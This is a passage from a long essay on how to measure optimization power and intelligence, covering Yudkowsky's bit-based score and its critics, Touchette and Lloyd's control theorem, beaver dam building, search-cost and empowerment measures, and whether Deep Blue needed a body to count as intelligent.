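Choosing the default may also be most of the difficulty in measuring influence. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score depends heavily on where the agent is. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, though both are equally easy to press. The commenter argued that setting the default correctly requires already knowing what makes some results harder to reach than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to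 determine.

Another commenter objected that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knows everything, because no result would surprise them. The reply was that the observer should calculate how surprising the result would be if no optimizer were present. Reading the arm's program therefore doesn't lower the arm's score, but learning about the feeder rightly does, because the feeder would have been there without the arm.

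Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that some optimizer was at work. One reader compared this to a well-known mistake in statistics. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared to without one, and the score reflects only the chance of doing that well without one. Suppose a working arm always sorts perfectly, and an inspector finds a tray that is one swap off. Chance produces a tray at least that good only once in about 79,000 tries, but a working arm can't have sorted it. Using results as evidence of intelligence therefore requires some idea of what an intelligent system would have done, as well as a low probability of doing that well by chance.

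### Versions that allow for luck and utility

The original measure scores a single outcome, so an arm that throws the blocks and happens to sort them gets the full 21.8 bits. Scores also add up across runs, so two perfect trays in a row score 43.6 bits. One of Yudkowsky's readers found it odd that a mechanical puzzle-solver should become more powerful each time somebody gives it the puzzle. The reader proposed calling the score of one run the "pressure exerted" and keeping "optimization power" for the average over the outcomes the machine tends to produce.

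mattmacdermott similarly defines the power of an action as its average score. This deals with luck but not with risk. Suppose a careful arm always finishes one swap off, for 16.3 bits. A reckless arm sorts perfectly four times in five and otherwise scatters the blocks at random, for an average of 17.6. The reckless arm scores higher even if its owner would much rather never see a scattered tray.

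Accounting for how much better one outcome is than another, and not only which is better, requires a utility function. But utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences unchanged, so it should also leave the score unchanged.

A simple attempt fails this test. It replaces the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of the average utility that those outcomes contribute. Suppose a tray's utility is the number of blocks in the right bin, which averages exactly 1 for a random tray. A perfect sort then contributes 10 ÷ 3,628,800 of the average utility, which gives 18.5 bits. Adding 3 to every utility raises the average to 4 and changes the share to 13 ÷ (4 × 3,628,800). The score rises to 20.1 bits, although the owner's preferences are the same.

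*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring every utility from the worst outcome on the list, which gives 18.5 bits in both cases. But the score then depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome is impossible, and an impossible event should not affect how well the arm did. With the share defined as above, adding an explosion with a utility of minus one million and no chance of happening raises the score from 18.5 to 21.8 bits, although mattmacdermott says such additions can make the score arbitrarily low. The score rises because all real trays are almost equally good compared with the explosion, so the differences in their utility stop mattering and the original score returns.

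John Wentworth, who also writes on LessWrong, instead converts the utility function into a probability distribution in which better outcomes are more probable. He shows that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world with a code based on that distribution. Each extra unit of expected utility saves one bit. If each correctly placed block is worth 1 unit, a perfect sort takes 2 fewer bits to describe than a tray with two blocks swapped. If each is worth 5, it takes 10 fewer. The equivalence is exact, but the number of bits depends on an arbitrary choice of unit for utility.

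A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), states the properties such a measure should have and proves that no measure can have them all. It also presents a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that lacks one of these properties. For the block arm, the original score with an explicit baseline is still the easiest to interpret. It can compare two arms on the same task, but it doesn't account for the resources each one used.

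### Toby Ord's ten million bits

The best-known objection came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who commented in 2008 under the name "Toby". His LessWrong account lists the comments. Ord compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits.

In the first task, no two consecutive digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song, which would last a little over a minute at a common quality setting. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less. If a tenth of the digits could take any value without spoiling the song, it would score at most nine million bits. Yet producing a good song takes far more work than printing ten million ones, which a few lines of code can do. In his reply, Yudkowsky calls the first task the "alternating-bits problem".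 That is not quite what Ord described, but there are also only two strictly alternating strings, so the score would be the same.

The same objection applies to the block arm. Suppose the labels are city names, and the arm must put them in the order of the shortest route through all ten cities, starting from the route's northern end. Exactly one arrangement is right (barring ties), so success scores 21.8 bits, the same as for alphabetical order, but finding the route takes much more calculation. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) made a similar comparison between subtraction and satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. The two problems can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving each. A pocket calculator would then have as much optimization power as a machine that could solve some of the hardest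 problems in computing.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy to Ord because a human mind sees the short program without noticing any effort. A mind that couldn't see the pattern might struggle over every digit but find it very easy to compose songs. If people could only submit random strings to a sealed box that answered yes or no, the first task really would be harder. Yudkowsky concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated notion than optimization and has to be built from it. He added that it is more natural to speak of optimized performance across many problems than on one.

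The part about the sealed box is correct, because with random guesses and yes-or-no answers, each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries. But another reader pointed out that the box changes the problem by not showing how close each string came. With that feedback, the first task would again be much easier than the song. Real tasks usually provide such feedback; for example, a robot arm can detect which blocks are out of place.

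With this reply, optimization power can still measure how rare a result is, but we have to concede that it doesn't measure how much thought the result took. Yudkowsky had already accepted this in part when he told Robin Hanson, in the same discussion, that intelligence was not simply a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. Ord answered by asking for a worked example that went from optimization power to intelligence. The request was fair, because the formula includes neither the easy program nor the ease of finding it, and Yudkowsky's reply depends on both.

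### How much the arm has to sense

Even if the score doesn't show how much thinking a system did, it may show how much information the system had to gather. Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit of this kind in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They stated it in terms of entropy, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify a system's state. A tray in a completely random order has an entropy of 21.8 bits, and a tray that is certain to be in label order has an entropy of zero.

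They compare controllers that sense the system with controllers that don't. In Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), a hand brake is an example of the second kind, because it does the same thing whatever state the car is in. The theorem can be written as follows:

entropy removed ≤ most entropy removable without sensing + information sensed

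The last term is the mutual information between the system's starting state and the controller's action, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

The proof treats one action at a time. On the occasions when a sensing controller chose a particular action, it did what a blind controller with that action would have done, but from a narrower range of starting states. It therefore can't have removed more entropy from that range than the best blind controller could. Its only other advantage is the narrowing itself, which on average equals the information it sensed. Because the comparison starts from this narrower range, the blind maximum must cover every possible distribution of starting states, as *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, emphasises.

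Now suppose the arm can only rearrange blocks. Without sensing, it has to follow a routine such as "exchange the blocks in bins 1 and 4, then those in bins 2 and 9". No two of the 3,628,800 starting arrangements end up the same under such a routine, so a random tray stays random. Choosing among routines by coin toss doesn't help. The arm therefore can't remove any entropy without sensing, and to sort every random tray perfectly it needs at least 21.8 bits of information about the starting arrangement.

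Reading the labels provides exactly that. The first label narrows ten possibilities to one, which provides 3.3 bits. The second narrows nine to one, and after nine labels the last block is known. If the camera fails after five labels, the arm has 14.9 bits. It can put those five blocks where they belong, but the other five could be in any of 120 orders, which leaves 6.9 bits of entropy.

If each block has its own shape and each bin has a matching hole above it, shaking the blocks over the holes until they have all dropped through will sort them. Every starting arrangement ends in the same final one, so the shaking removes all 21.8 bits without a camera, a label or any choice of action. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which requires no information when the available actions themselves turn many states into one. The two machines produce identical trays and get the same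 score for optimization power, even though one of them relies on the shape of its body for sorting that an observer might have attributed to thought.

*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the same theorem, gives a more familiar pair of examples. Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones both reduce the noise their wearer hears, but only the headphones carry information about the sound, which they pick up and cancel with an inverted wave.

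The theorem requires the observer to say what belongs to the controller and what belongs to its surroundings, so it doesn't settle whether the holes sense the blocks. Here the controller is the shaker, which treats every tray alike. An observer who counts the holes as part of the machine may prefer to say that it detects shapes, since each hole lets through only the right one. Even then, the third premise, that the system itself does the work, is in doubt, because the person who cut the holes worked out in advance where each block should go.

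The bound can also be far too low. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks one of 32 five-digit binary strings and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the original string. A player who sees the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. A blind player can remove at most 1 bit, even with the most favourable mix of starting strings, so the theorem shows only that the player had at least 1.17 bits of information, though the player actually had 4. If the computer picks only strings ending in 1, the same player removes all the entropy, and the bound rises to 3 bits.

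A robot can also remove entropy without reaching the goal. Suppose a faulty arm reads every label and then puts each block one bin too far to the right, with the last block going into the first bin. Its trays are completely predictable, so it has removed 21.8 bits of entropy. But each tray is nine swaps from perfectly sorted, the worst possible distance, so the arm scores 0 bits of optimization power.

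The theorem offers limited help with the fourth premise, which requires prediction. It shows that a machine whose body can't sort the blocks blind needs information about their present state to succeed consistently. A machine can have that information without forecasting anything, as a thermostat does when it registers that a room is too cold. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* therefore treats such information as probably necessary for a model of the world, but not sufficient.

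An inspector can at least tell which kind of machine is on the bench by covering its camera and starting it from many random trays. The arm that relies on labels will almost always fail, while the shaker with the shaped holes will still sort perfectly.

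## Coral reefs, beaver dams and what their builders spent

The block arm scores 21.8 bits for a perfectly sorted tray, whether it took one attempt or a million. The score ignores the time and effort spent, which matters a great deal when the builder has had millions of years. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), Marvin Minsky answered an imaginary critic who pointed out that people credit the builders of the pyramids with intelligence, yet coral animals build on an even larger scale.

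Minsky, who like McCarthy was a founder of AI research, was asking whether people could talk to aliens. He used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, such as those involved in building spaceships. He wrote that coral animals only seem to solve such problems, and that "speed is what distinguishes intelligence". Evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, whereas people took hundreds of person-years. A person might need several years to work out how to build a beaver's dam, but no beaver could learn to build one without the machinery its genes build in its brain. Minsky said this machinery isn't intelligence, because it doesn't seem able to solve a wide range of new problems.

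His figures measure the total years of life that went into the discovery more than the time it took, since ten billion birds live a trillion bird-years in a century. The comparison also makes people look slightly more capable than they were, because they could watch birds and knew that flight was possible.

### Oxygen, dams and wings

About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen from photosynthesising microbes began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. Few living things have had as much physical influence on the planet, but the microbes were not steering towards this change. The oxygen was a waste product, and they would have grown just as well if it had vanished.

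An observer could still name "an atmosphere rich in oxygen" as the goal and calculate a high score in bits. Disturbing the outcome would reveal the mistake, because a system pursuing that goal would correct for the disturbance. Yudkowsky gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. Its impact would be huge, but with enough warning a can of black paint could deflect it, and the asteroid would do nothing to get back on course. A tiger, by contrast, keeps following a person who dodges or hides.

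Beavers are more like the tiger. They prefer deep, slow-flowing water, where they are safer from predators, according to *Beaver*, a review of research on the animals. They therefore build dams mainly on small streams, where the water is normally less than 0.7 metres deep. The dams also affect people downstream. *Beaver dams attenuate flow*, a study of several sites in England, found that they lower the peak flow after rainstorms, even in large floods. Only the pond counts as steering, because flood control is a side effect.

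Beavers seem to largely inherit their building method. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* reports that in the 1960s the Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson caught four adult beavers to find out whether beavers learn to build. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, he raised young beavers apart from their parents and released them in running water, where they built dams with their parents' techniques. In still or silent water, beavers dug into the mud and built nothing. When Wilsson played the sound of water running over rocks, they built on top of the loudspeaker.

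Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, tested a single young beaver. It showed no systematic response to the water level, which determines a pond's depth, but tried hard to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided the sound. A rule such as "cover the noise of running water" would normally produce a pond, because the noise comes from where the water is escaping. A loudspeaker playing that noise misdirects a beaver that follows the rule, much as a faulty sensor makes a thermostat hold the wrong temperature.

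Other observations suggest more flexibility. *Activity of beavers as an ecological factor that affects the benthos*, a study of a Polish river, describes safety as the main motive for building and sound as a trigger only in specific cases. Dams differ greatly with the stream and the materials at hand, although a fixed rule would also produce such differences. Beavers also cut pieces of wood to fit particular leaks, which is harder to explain by a rule about noise. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Animal Minds*, the zoologist Donald Griffin used that example to argue that animals think consciously.

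University of Minnesota Libraries' *Beavers Revisited* (2013) describes young beavers that grew up without parents in a campus pool. Before their first winter, they began building a raft of twigs and branches as a food store they could reach under ice. They didn't start one before their second winter. They may have learned that they didn't need a store because people brought them food, or the pool may have stopped triggering the routine. Science Friday's *Honoring The Deep Weirdness That Is The Beaver* acknowledges that nobody really understands how much of dam building is intelligence and how much is instinct. The beaver is therefore a poor counterexample to the claim that results show intelligence, because a defender of that claim can say that beavers have some intelligence.

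Natural selection is a better test case. It produced the beaver's routine, the bee's hive and the bird's wing by keeping the variants that left more offspring. It also reaches similar solutions from different starting points, as when wings evolved separately in birds and bats. These solutions would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance, and selection produced them without a designer. It therefore plausibly satisfies the first three premises of the argument for intelligence. It fails the fourth, because mutations arise without any prediction of their effects. Anyone who accepts the constitution reading, on which intelligence consists in getting results, must either call natural selection intelligent or give up that reading.

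Yudkowsky instead changes the definition. He calls evolution the "degenerate case of design with intelligence equal to zero". One of his readers objected that evolution has improved its own search, for example through sexual reproduction and mutation rates that respond to stress, and considered evolution a very alien form of intelligence.

### Charging for time and trials

Yudkowsky's new definition of intelligence, from October 2008, was efficient cross-domain optimization. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises this as optimization power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. The efficiency requirement counts against natural selection, which tries out its designs on millions of real organisms. The cross-domain requirement counts against the beaver, which can't build a hive, just as a bee can't build a dam.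 A person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength.

A senior AI researcher once suggested measuring an AI system by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this counted the resources a system uses as achievements. He compared his objection to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that people should think of lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced.

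A fair comparison between people and natural selection would give both the same amount of time and the same number of experiments. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky estimates that natural selection has had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments, and expects that human engineers given as much would make products far superior to biology. Nobody can test this directly. If each experiment were a blind guess with a yes-or-no answer, 10⁴⁴ of them would on average find a single sequence of 73 DNA letters, or 146 bits. Many genes are far longer, so natural selection must do much better than blind guessing, which it does by keeping partial successes. A human engineer can also reject a whole class of designs without building any of them.

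Dividing by resources can rank a less capable machine as more intelligent. One commenter imagined a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a third-grader and a phone that thinks at the level of a second-grader using a thousandth of the resources. The phone would score higher, yet most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent.

Yudkowsky admitted that simply dividing bits by calculations was naive. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion calculations. But doubling the number of blind guesses gains only one bit, so the second mind, which achieves 40 more bits with twice the calculations, is probably much better designed.

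### Hanson's production function

Robin Hanson thought that dividing output by total input made little sense, because output depends on many inputs that have no common unit. Economists instead estimate a production function, which gives the output of a task for each combination of inputs. They can then calculate how much output changes when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

Suppose four workers with one excavator build 40 metres of earth dam a week. With a fifth worker they build 44 metres, and with a second excavator 70. With the original crew and machine but a better engineer in charge, they build 52. Dividing output by "total resources" would require adding workers to excavators. A production function treats them as separate inputs, so the extra 12 metres can be attributed to the better engineer. Hanson pointed out that researchers already study how people's output varies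 with IQ in this way, and that even this is hard. Extending it to any system at any task would be much harder, and someone would still have to decide which inputs or features count as the system's intelligence.

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's method also involves division, since it compares a small change in output with a small change in input. His better objection was that some outputs can't be counted in interchangeable units the way metres of dam can. A second copy of a scientific hypothesis or a new drug's design adds almost nothing. Market prices would give everything a common unit, but then the measure would depend on how intelligently traders set the prices, and it couldn't be used to measure the intelligence of the whole economy. A creative mind may also find a way to reach the goal without the listed inputs, making the list obsolete.

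Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one system above another if it does better with the same resources, and leaves some pairs unranked. An engineer who builds a longer dam than a rival with the same crew, machines and time ranks above that rival. If the longer dam took fewer workers but more fuel, neither engineer ranks above the other unless somebody decides how to weigh fuel against labor. If Yudkowsky's guess about the contest is right, a partial ordering can put people above natural selection without measuring how far above.

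### Work for each unit of erased information

Two recent proposals return to a single number. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, uses physics to choose the units:

intelligence = goal-directed work ÷ information irreversibly processed

A machine processes information irreversibly when it merges distinct states, for example by overwriting a memory cell without keeping a record of its old contents. This must release a minimum amount of heat, called Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased at room temperature. Fagan counts information in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

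The work in the formula is the energy that the system causes its surroundings to dissipate, minus what they would have dissipated if the system had stayed passive. A landslide that a machine only observes therefore doesn't count toward its work. When there is a particular goal, only work that serves that goal counts.

At 10 °C outside, the heater in the earlier thermostat example averages 1,000 watts, or 3.6 million joules an hour. Suppose the thermostat checks the temperature every ten seconds and each time overwrites one bit that is equally likely to be "on" or "off". It then erases 360 bits an hour, or 250 nats, and scores about 14,400 joules per nat. A learned program that ran the same heater equally well but erased a billion bits an hour would score 0.005 joules per nat, so by this formula the thermostat would be almost three million times as intelligent as the program.

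A defender could answer that the thermostat really is the more efficient design for this one job. But the formula doesn't account for other jobs, so the program gets no credit if it can also run a greenhouse. A thermostat in a draughtier house would also score higher, because the same switch would control more heat. Fagan wants to include such leverage, and gives the example of a single flipped bit that triggers a large automated action. The definition of work is also a problem, because it subtracts any energy that stays available in the surroundings. A frictionless crane that lifted a steel beam would score zero, since the raised beam would still store all the energy the crane supplied.

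### Search costs of an amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare a system with a blind searcher facing the same problem:

*K* = log₁₀ (cost of blind search ÷ cost of the system's own search)

A system no better than chance has a *K* of 0, and each additional unit means a tenfold reduction in the search needed. A blind machine trying random arrangements of the ten blocks takes 3,628,800 attempts on average to find the perfect one. An arm that succeeds at the first attempt has a *K* of 6.6, which is 21.8 bits converted to powers of ten. An arm that needs a hundred attempts has a *K* of 4.6. The measure starts from the rarity of the result and subtracts for the amount of search used to reach it.

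Chis-Ciure and Levin's first case is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food 100 micrometres away. An amoeba wandering at random would cover 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by that rate gives a random-walk time of roughly 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A real amoeba takes about 100 seconds, so its *K* is between 2.2 and 2.3. Another standard formula halves the random-walk time, which lowers *K* by only 0.3.

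The second case is a flatworm in water containing barium chloride, which destroys the heads of most worms within three days. By day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate the poison. About 2,700 genes differ in activity between these heads and ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of them, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. That is about 2 × 10²¹ times as long as 37 days, which gives a *K* of about 21.

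Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline very conservative, but the figure of ten genes is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. If the worm needed the right change in only three genes, the blind search would take about 112 years and *K* would be 3. With two genes it would take 46 days and *K* would be 0.1, so the worm would hardly beat chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million did, a *K* of 21 would fall to 15. The figure for the amoeba is much more reliable because researchers have measured how fast amoebas wander.

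*K* also doesn't count the evolution that produced the searcher. The amoeba inherits its ability to follow a trail, just as the beaver inherits its routine. The flatworm more plausibly found something new, since its ancestors are unlikely to have met such high doses of barium, and it loses its tolerance after 30 days in fresh water.

Natural selection could have a very high *K*. If every correct letter in a sequence of 100 DNA letters helps an organism survive, trying the three alternatives at each position and keeping any improvement takes at most 300 trials. Blind guessing would take about 10⁶⁰, so *K* is roughly 58. Yudkowsky's score of zero came from comparing evolution with human designers. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that *K* is only as good as its baseline. They also grant that a high *K* does not by itself establish thought in their critics' demanding sense, which involves representing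 things and sometimes getting them wrong.

### A machine on another planet

An observer often has only the finished product and no record of the search that produced it. Yudkowsky imagined finding a machine on an alien planet, full of meshing gears and with large currents running through superconducting cables. He would have no idea what it was for, yet he would feel sure that something intelligent had made it. This seems to conflict with his view that judging a result requires some idea of the goal.

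His solution is that many different goals create the same smaller problems. A maker who wants anything to last needs a material that keeps its shape, such as metal. A maker who generates force in one place and uses it in another needs a way to transmit it, such as gears, whereas most randomly shaped wheels would jam or fly apart. An explorer can see that the machine solves these problems without knowing what it ultimately does. The inference still assumes that the aliens' goals have some order, because if they wanted something different at every moment and place, what they built would look no better designed than a heap of dust.

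Several readers noticed that this resembles the watchmaker argument, in which the theologian William Paley inferred a divine designer from the intricacy of living things. One replied that organisms really are highly optimized, as Paley observed, but that he drew the wrong conclusion. Another pointed out that evolution has produced gears and electricity generators. Young planthoppers have meshing gears on their hind legs, and electric eels generate hundreds of volts.

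Intricacy alone is therefore weak evidence of a mind. A reader contrasted a pile of mud, which would take an enormous amount of information to copy exactly, with a salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron, which could be described in a few sentences. The crystal is much better evidence of deliberate work because salt naturally forms cubes. An observer has to know what else could have produced the object to draw that conclusion, and an explorer on a strange planet may not know what its chemistry and wildlife can do.

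An explorer also can't tell from the machine alone how many failures came before it. Yudkowsky argues that people believe somebody must have designed the butterfly because they see the butterfly and not the vast trail of trial and error behind it. The explorer could dig for earlier versions of the machine. Layers of fossils in which each gear differs only slightly from the last would suggest a slow process like natural selection, while a few discarded prototypes and a sudden change of design would suggest engineers. If the makers were still alive, the explorer could set them an unfamiliar problem and see how many attempts they needed.

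## A chess computer with no hands

Natural selection raises doubts about whether physical results are enough to show intelligence. A separate question is whether intelligence requires physical results at all, and the best test is a machine that does almost nothing to the physical world. In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue had no arm, so a member of IBM's team sat at the board, moved its pieces and typed in Kasparov's moves.

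Deep Blue had an actuator in the broad sense, since its operator could read its moves on a screen. But it output very little information. A player usually has about 35 legal moves in the middle of a game, so naming one takes about 5 bits. A 40-move game takes about 200 bits, the same as 25 typed characters.

Someone who says that intelligence requires physical influence may mean that an intelligent system needs limbs, that it needs some output, however slight, or only that it would get results if somebody connected it to suitable equipment.

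### Deep Blue and the inert metal box

In 2008, readers of Yudkowsky's essay defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization argued in the comments about whether intelligence depends on action. One reader found it odd to tie the two so closely, and thought of intelligence as something inside the mind that behaviour is an excellent cue to but doesn't define. The reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody were there to move its pieces, or if people couldn't make out what moves it had chosen. Someone replied by asking how, with no actuators at all, anyone could distinguish Deep Blue's intelligence from that of "a heavy inert metal box".

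The reader asked what intelligence is, but the reply was about how people detect it. A buried diamond is already hard, although nobody can demonstrate this until they scratch something with it. Similarly, Deep Blue could be good at chess in an empty room, with no one able to tell. This is compatible with the constitution reading, on which intelligence consists in getting results, if its defenders mean an ability to get them, just as hardness consists in what a thing would do to other things. The empty room refutes only the cruder view that intelligence consists in results a system has actually achieved. Yudkowsky's wooden wagon test had already avoided that view through its proviso about having hands.

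However, it is easy to claim an ability that nobody can observe. Another comment joked that a tree near the writer's home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate. The same excuse could be made for any object. Deep Blue differs from the tree because an engineer can attach a screen to it and good moves will appear. Somebody could build a device that converted the fluttering of leaves into good chess moves, but the device would have to work out the moves itself. It would play just as well attached to a different tree, which would show that the skill was in the device.

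An engineer could also study Deep Blue without waiting for a move. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) points out that chess masters could understand a log of its computations. IBM refused to give Kasparov these logs during the match. McDermott compares handing them over to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. So even detection doesn't strictly require the machine to act on anything, if somebody can read its internal records.

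The reader who began the exchange also imagined a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a nearly ideal way to get it. This machine has no target of its own, so it isn't steering in the strict sense. The reader would still call it intelligent. Its influence on the world would depend on whether anyone followed its advice. A robot could carry out the advice instead of a person, since some language models now direct robots.

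### Why Deep Blue was only slightly intelligent

After the match, many people denied that Deep Blue was intelligent, but few of them mentioned its lack of hands. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, IBM itself quickly played the machine down, partly because it didn't want the public to think of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In IBM's account, Kasparov played with insight and imagination, while Deep Blue just searched through billions of possibilities.

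McDermott, who a year earlier had told students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players, thought this was a bad argument. Any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that aren't intelligent, so an intelligent computer's computations would look just as blind. Each neuron in a brain also performs simple operations.

People told McDermott that grandmasters don't examine 200 million move sequences a second. He agreed that they probably don't, but asked how anyone could know, since people are unaware of most of what goes on in their own minds. A grandmaster's skill might come largely from unconsciously comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied earlier. The grandmaster would notice only that the right one came to mind, and onlookers would call this insight. If a computer made the same comparisons, everyone could see how laborious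 they were. McDermott concluded that if the unconscious process produces intelligent results, a program that produces essentially the same results is intelligent too. He compared denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

His own objection was that Deep Blue was too narrow. It could win a game but couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game afterwards. He called it a "little bit" intelligent. Only one of those failings involves hands, so giving it an arm would have done little to change his verdict. Yudkowsky observed that if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. Deep Blue could not have stopped him even with an arm, because its program represented pawns and bishops but not tables, feet or the machine itself.

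### Control in bits

The difference between what a system can work out and what its situation lets it do is easier to see with a measure of the second. Empowerment is such a measure. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat an agent's actions as a message that the agent sends through the world to its own sensors. The more of the message that gets through, the more control the agent has:

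empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all ways of choosing *A*

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions and *S* is what the agent's sensor reads *n* steps later. *I* is the mutual information between them:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) ÷ *p*(*s*)]

The sum covers every sequence *a* and every reading *s*. The world fixes *p*(*s*|*a*), the chance of each reading after each sequence. The maximum is over *p*(*a*), how often the agent picks each sequence. In empowerment, information passes from the action into what the agent senses later, whereas in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem it passes from the world into the controller's choice of action.

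If the result of every action is certain and the sensor can recognise it, the formula reduces to the base-two logarithm of the number of different results. For example, a robot on a square grid might be able to stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. Its sensor shows which cell it is in, and moving into a wall leaves it where it was. Klyubin and colleagues gave an agent the same five actions in an experiment on evolving sensors, and scored each sensor by four-step empowerment.

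| Robot's position | Cells within one step | Empowerment over one step | Cells within two steps | Empowerment over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| In a locked cell | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

The robot runs the same program in all four places. Turning the key in the lock removes all its empowerment without changing its code.

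Unreliable wheels also reduce empowerment. If every attempted move in the open fails half the time and leaves the robot where it was, one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to exactly 1 bit. A faulty sensor reduces it too. If the sensor shows the row but not the column, the robot can distinguish only three results, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. With a dead sensor its empowerment is zero, although it can still drive around the grid and knock things over.

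Empowerment therefore differs from physical influence. It measures both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013). Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. An animal living in total darkness that can produce a flash and see it gains empowerment, even if the flash is useless.

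At the start of a chess game, White has 20 legal moves. If Deep Blue is playing White, and an operator carries out its move and reports the new position, Deep Blue has log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, of one-step empowerment. A program that picks its moves at random has the same amount. Without the operator, both have zero. Empowerment depends on the available options and not on how well the agent would choose among them, so it is not evidence of how intelligent the agent is. Options that come from wealth or position also raise empowerment without being evidence of intelligence.

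An observer may learn more by watching the figure change. Klyubin and colleagues recount that strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly when players discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves open to them. A player who repeatedly escapes from cramped positions probably has some skill, as does a robot that escapes from a series of different locked rooms.

### How much help is fair

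IQ tests equalize circumstances by giving all candidates the same amount of time and no mechanical aids. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) extend this idea to machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Judging a language model by what its server does in a desert without power, or a driverless car by its results in a chess tournament, might be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for performing poorly in the sea. People also depend on a narrow range of conditions, since almost all human plans would fail at once in interstellar space or the Earth's crust.

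The unpowered server is a harder case than the disconnected Deep Blue because it computes nothing, while Deep Blue can still search for moves with its screen unplugged. It seems reasonable to treat the server like a sleeping grandmaster, who still knows how to play, since it could play if its power were restored. But a blank computer could also play well if given electricity and a chess program, and crediting it with that ability would be absurd. The help must not include the skill being tested. Electricity, a cable and an operator who moves pieces as instructed contain no knowledge of chess, but a chess program does.

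On these terms, a system can be intelligent without limbs, or even without producing any output at the time, as long as it would do well if given help that left the difficult part to it. Many people who build robots think this gives machines like Deep Blue far too much credit.

### Brooks and Harnad on the need for a body

Early AI researchers expected playing chess and answering questions to be the hardest tasks for a machine. According to Robohub, walking and finding food turned out to be at least as hard, and roboticists learned from watching animals that intelligence involves the whole body, not just the brain.

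Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the hard part of intelligence is moving around, sensing and staying alive in a changing world. He thought language, expert knowledge and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can do those things. He based this on how long each step took. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects and less than half a billion more to reach people, and writing is only about 5,000 years old.

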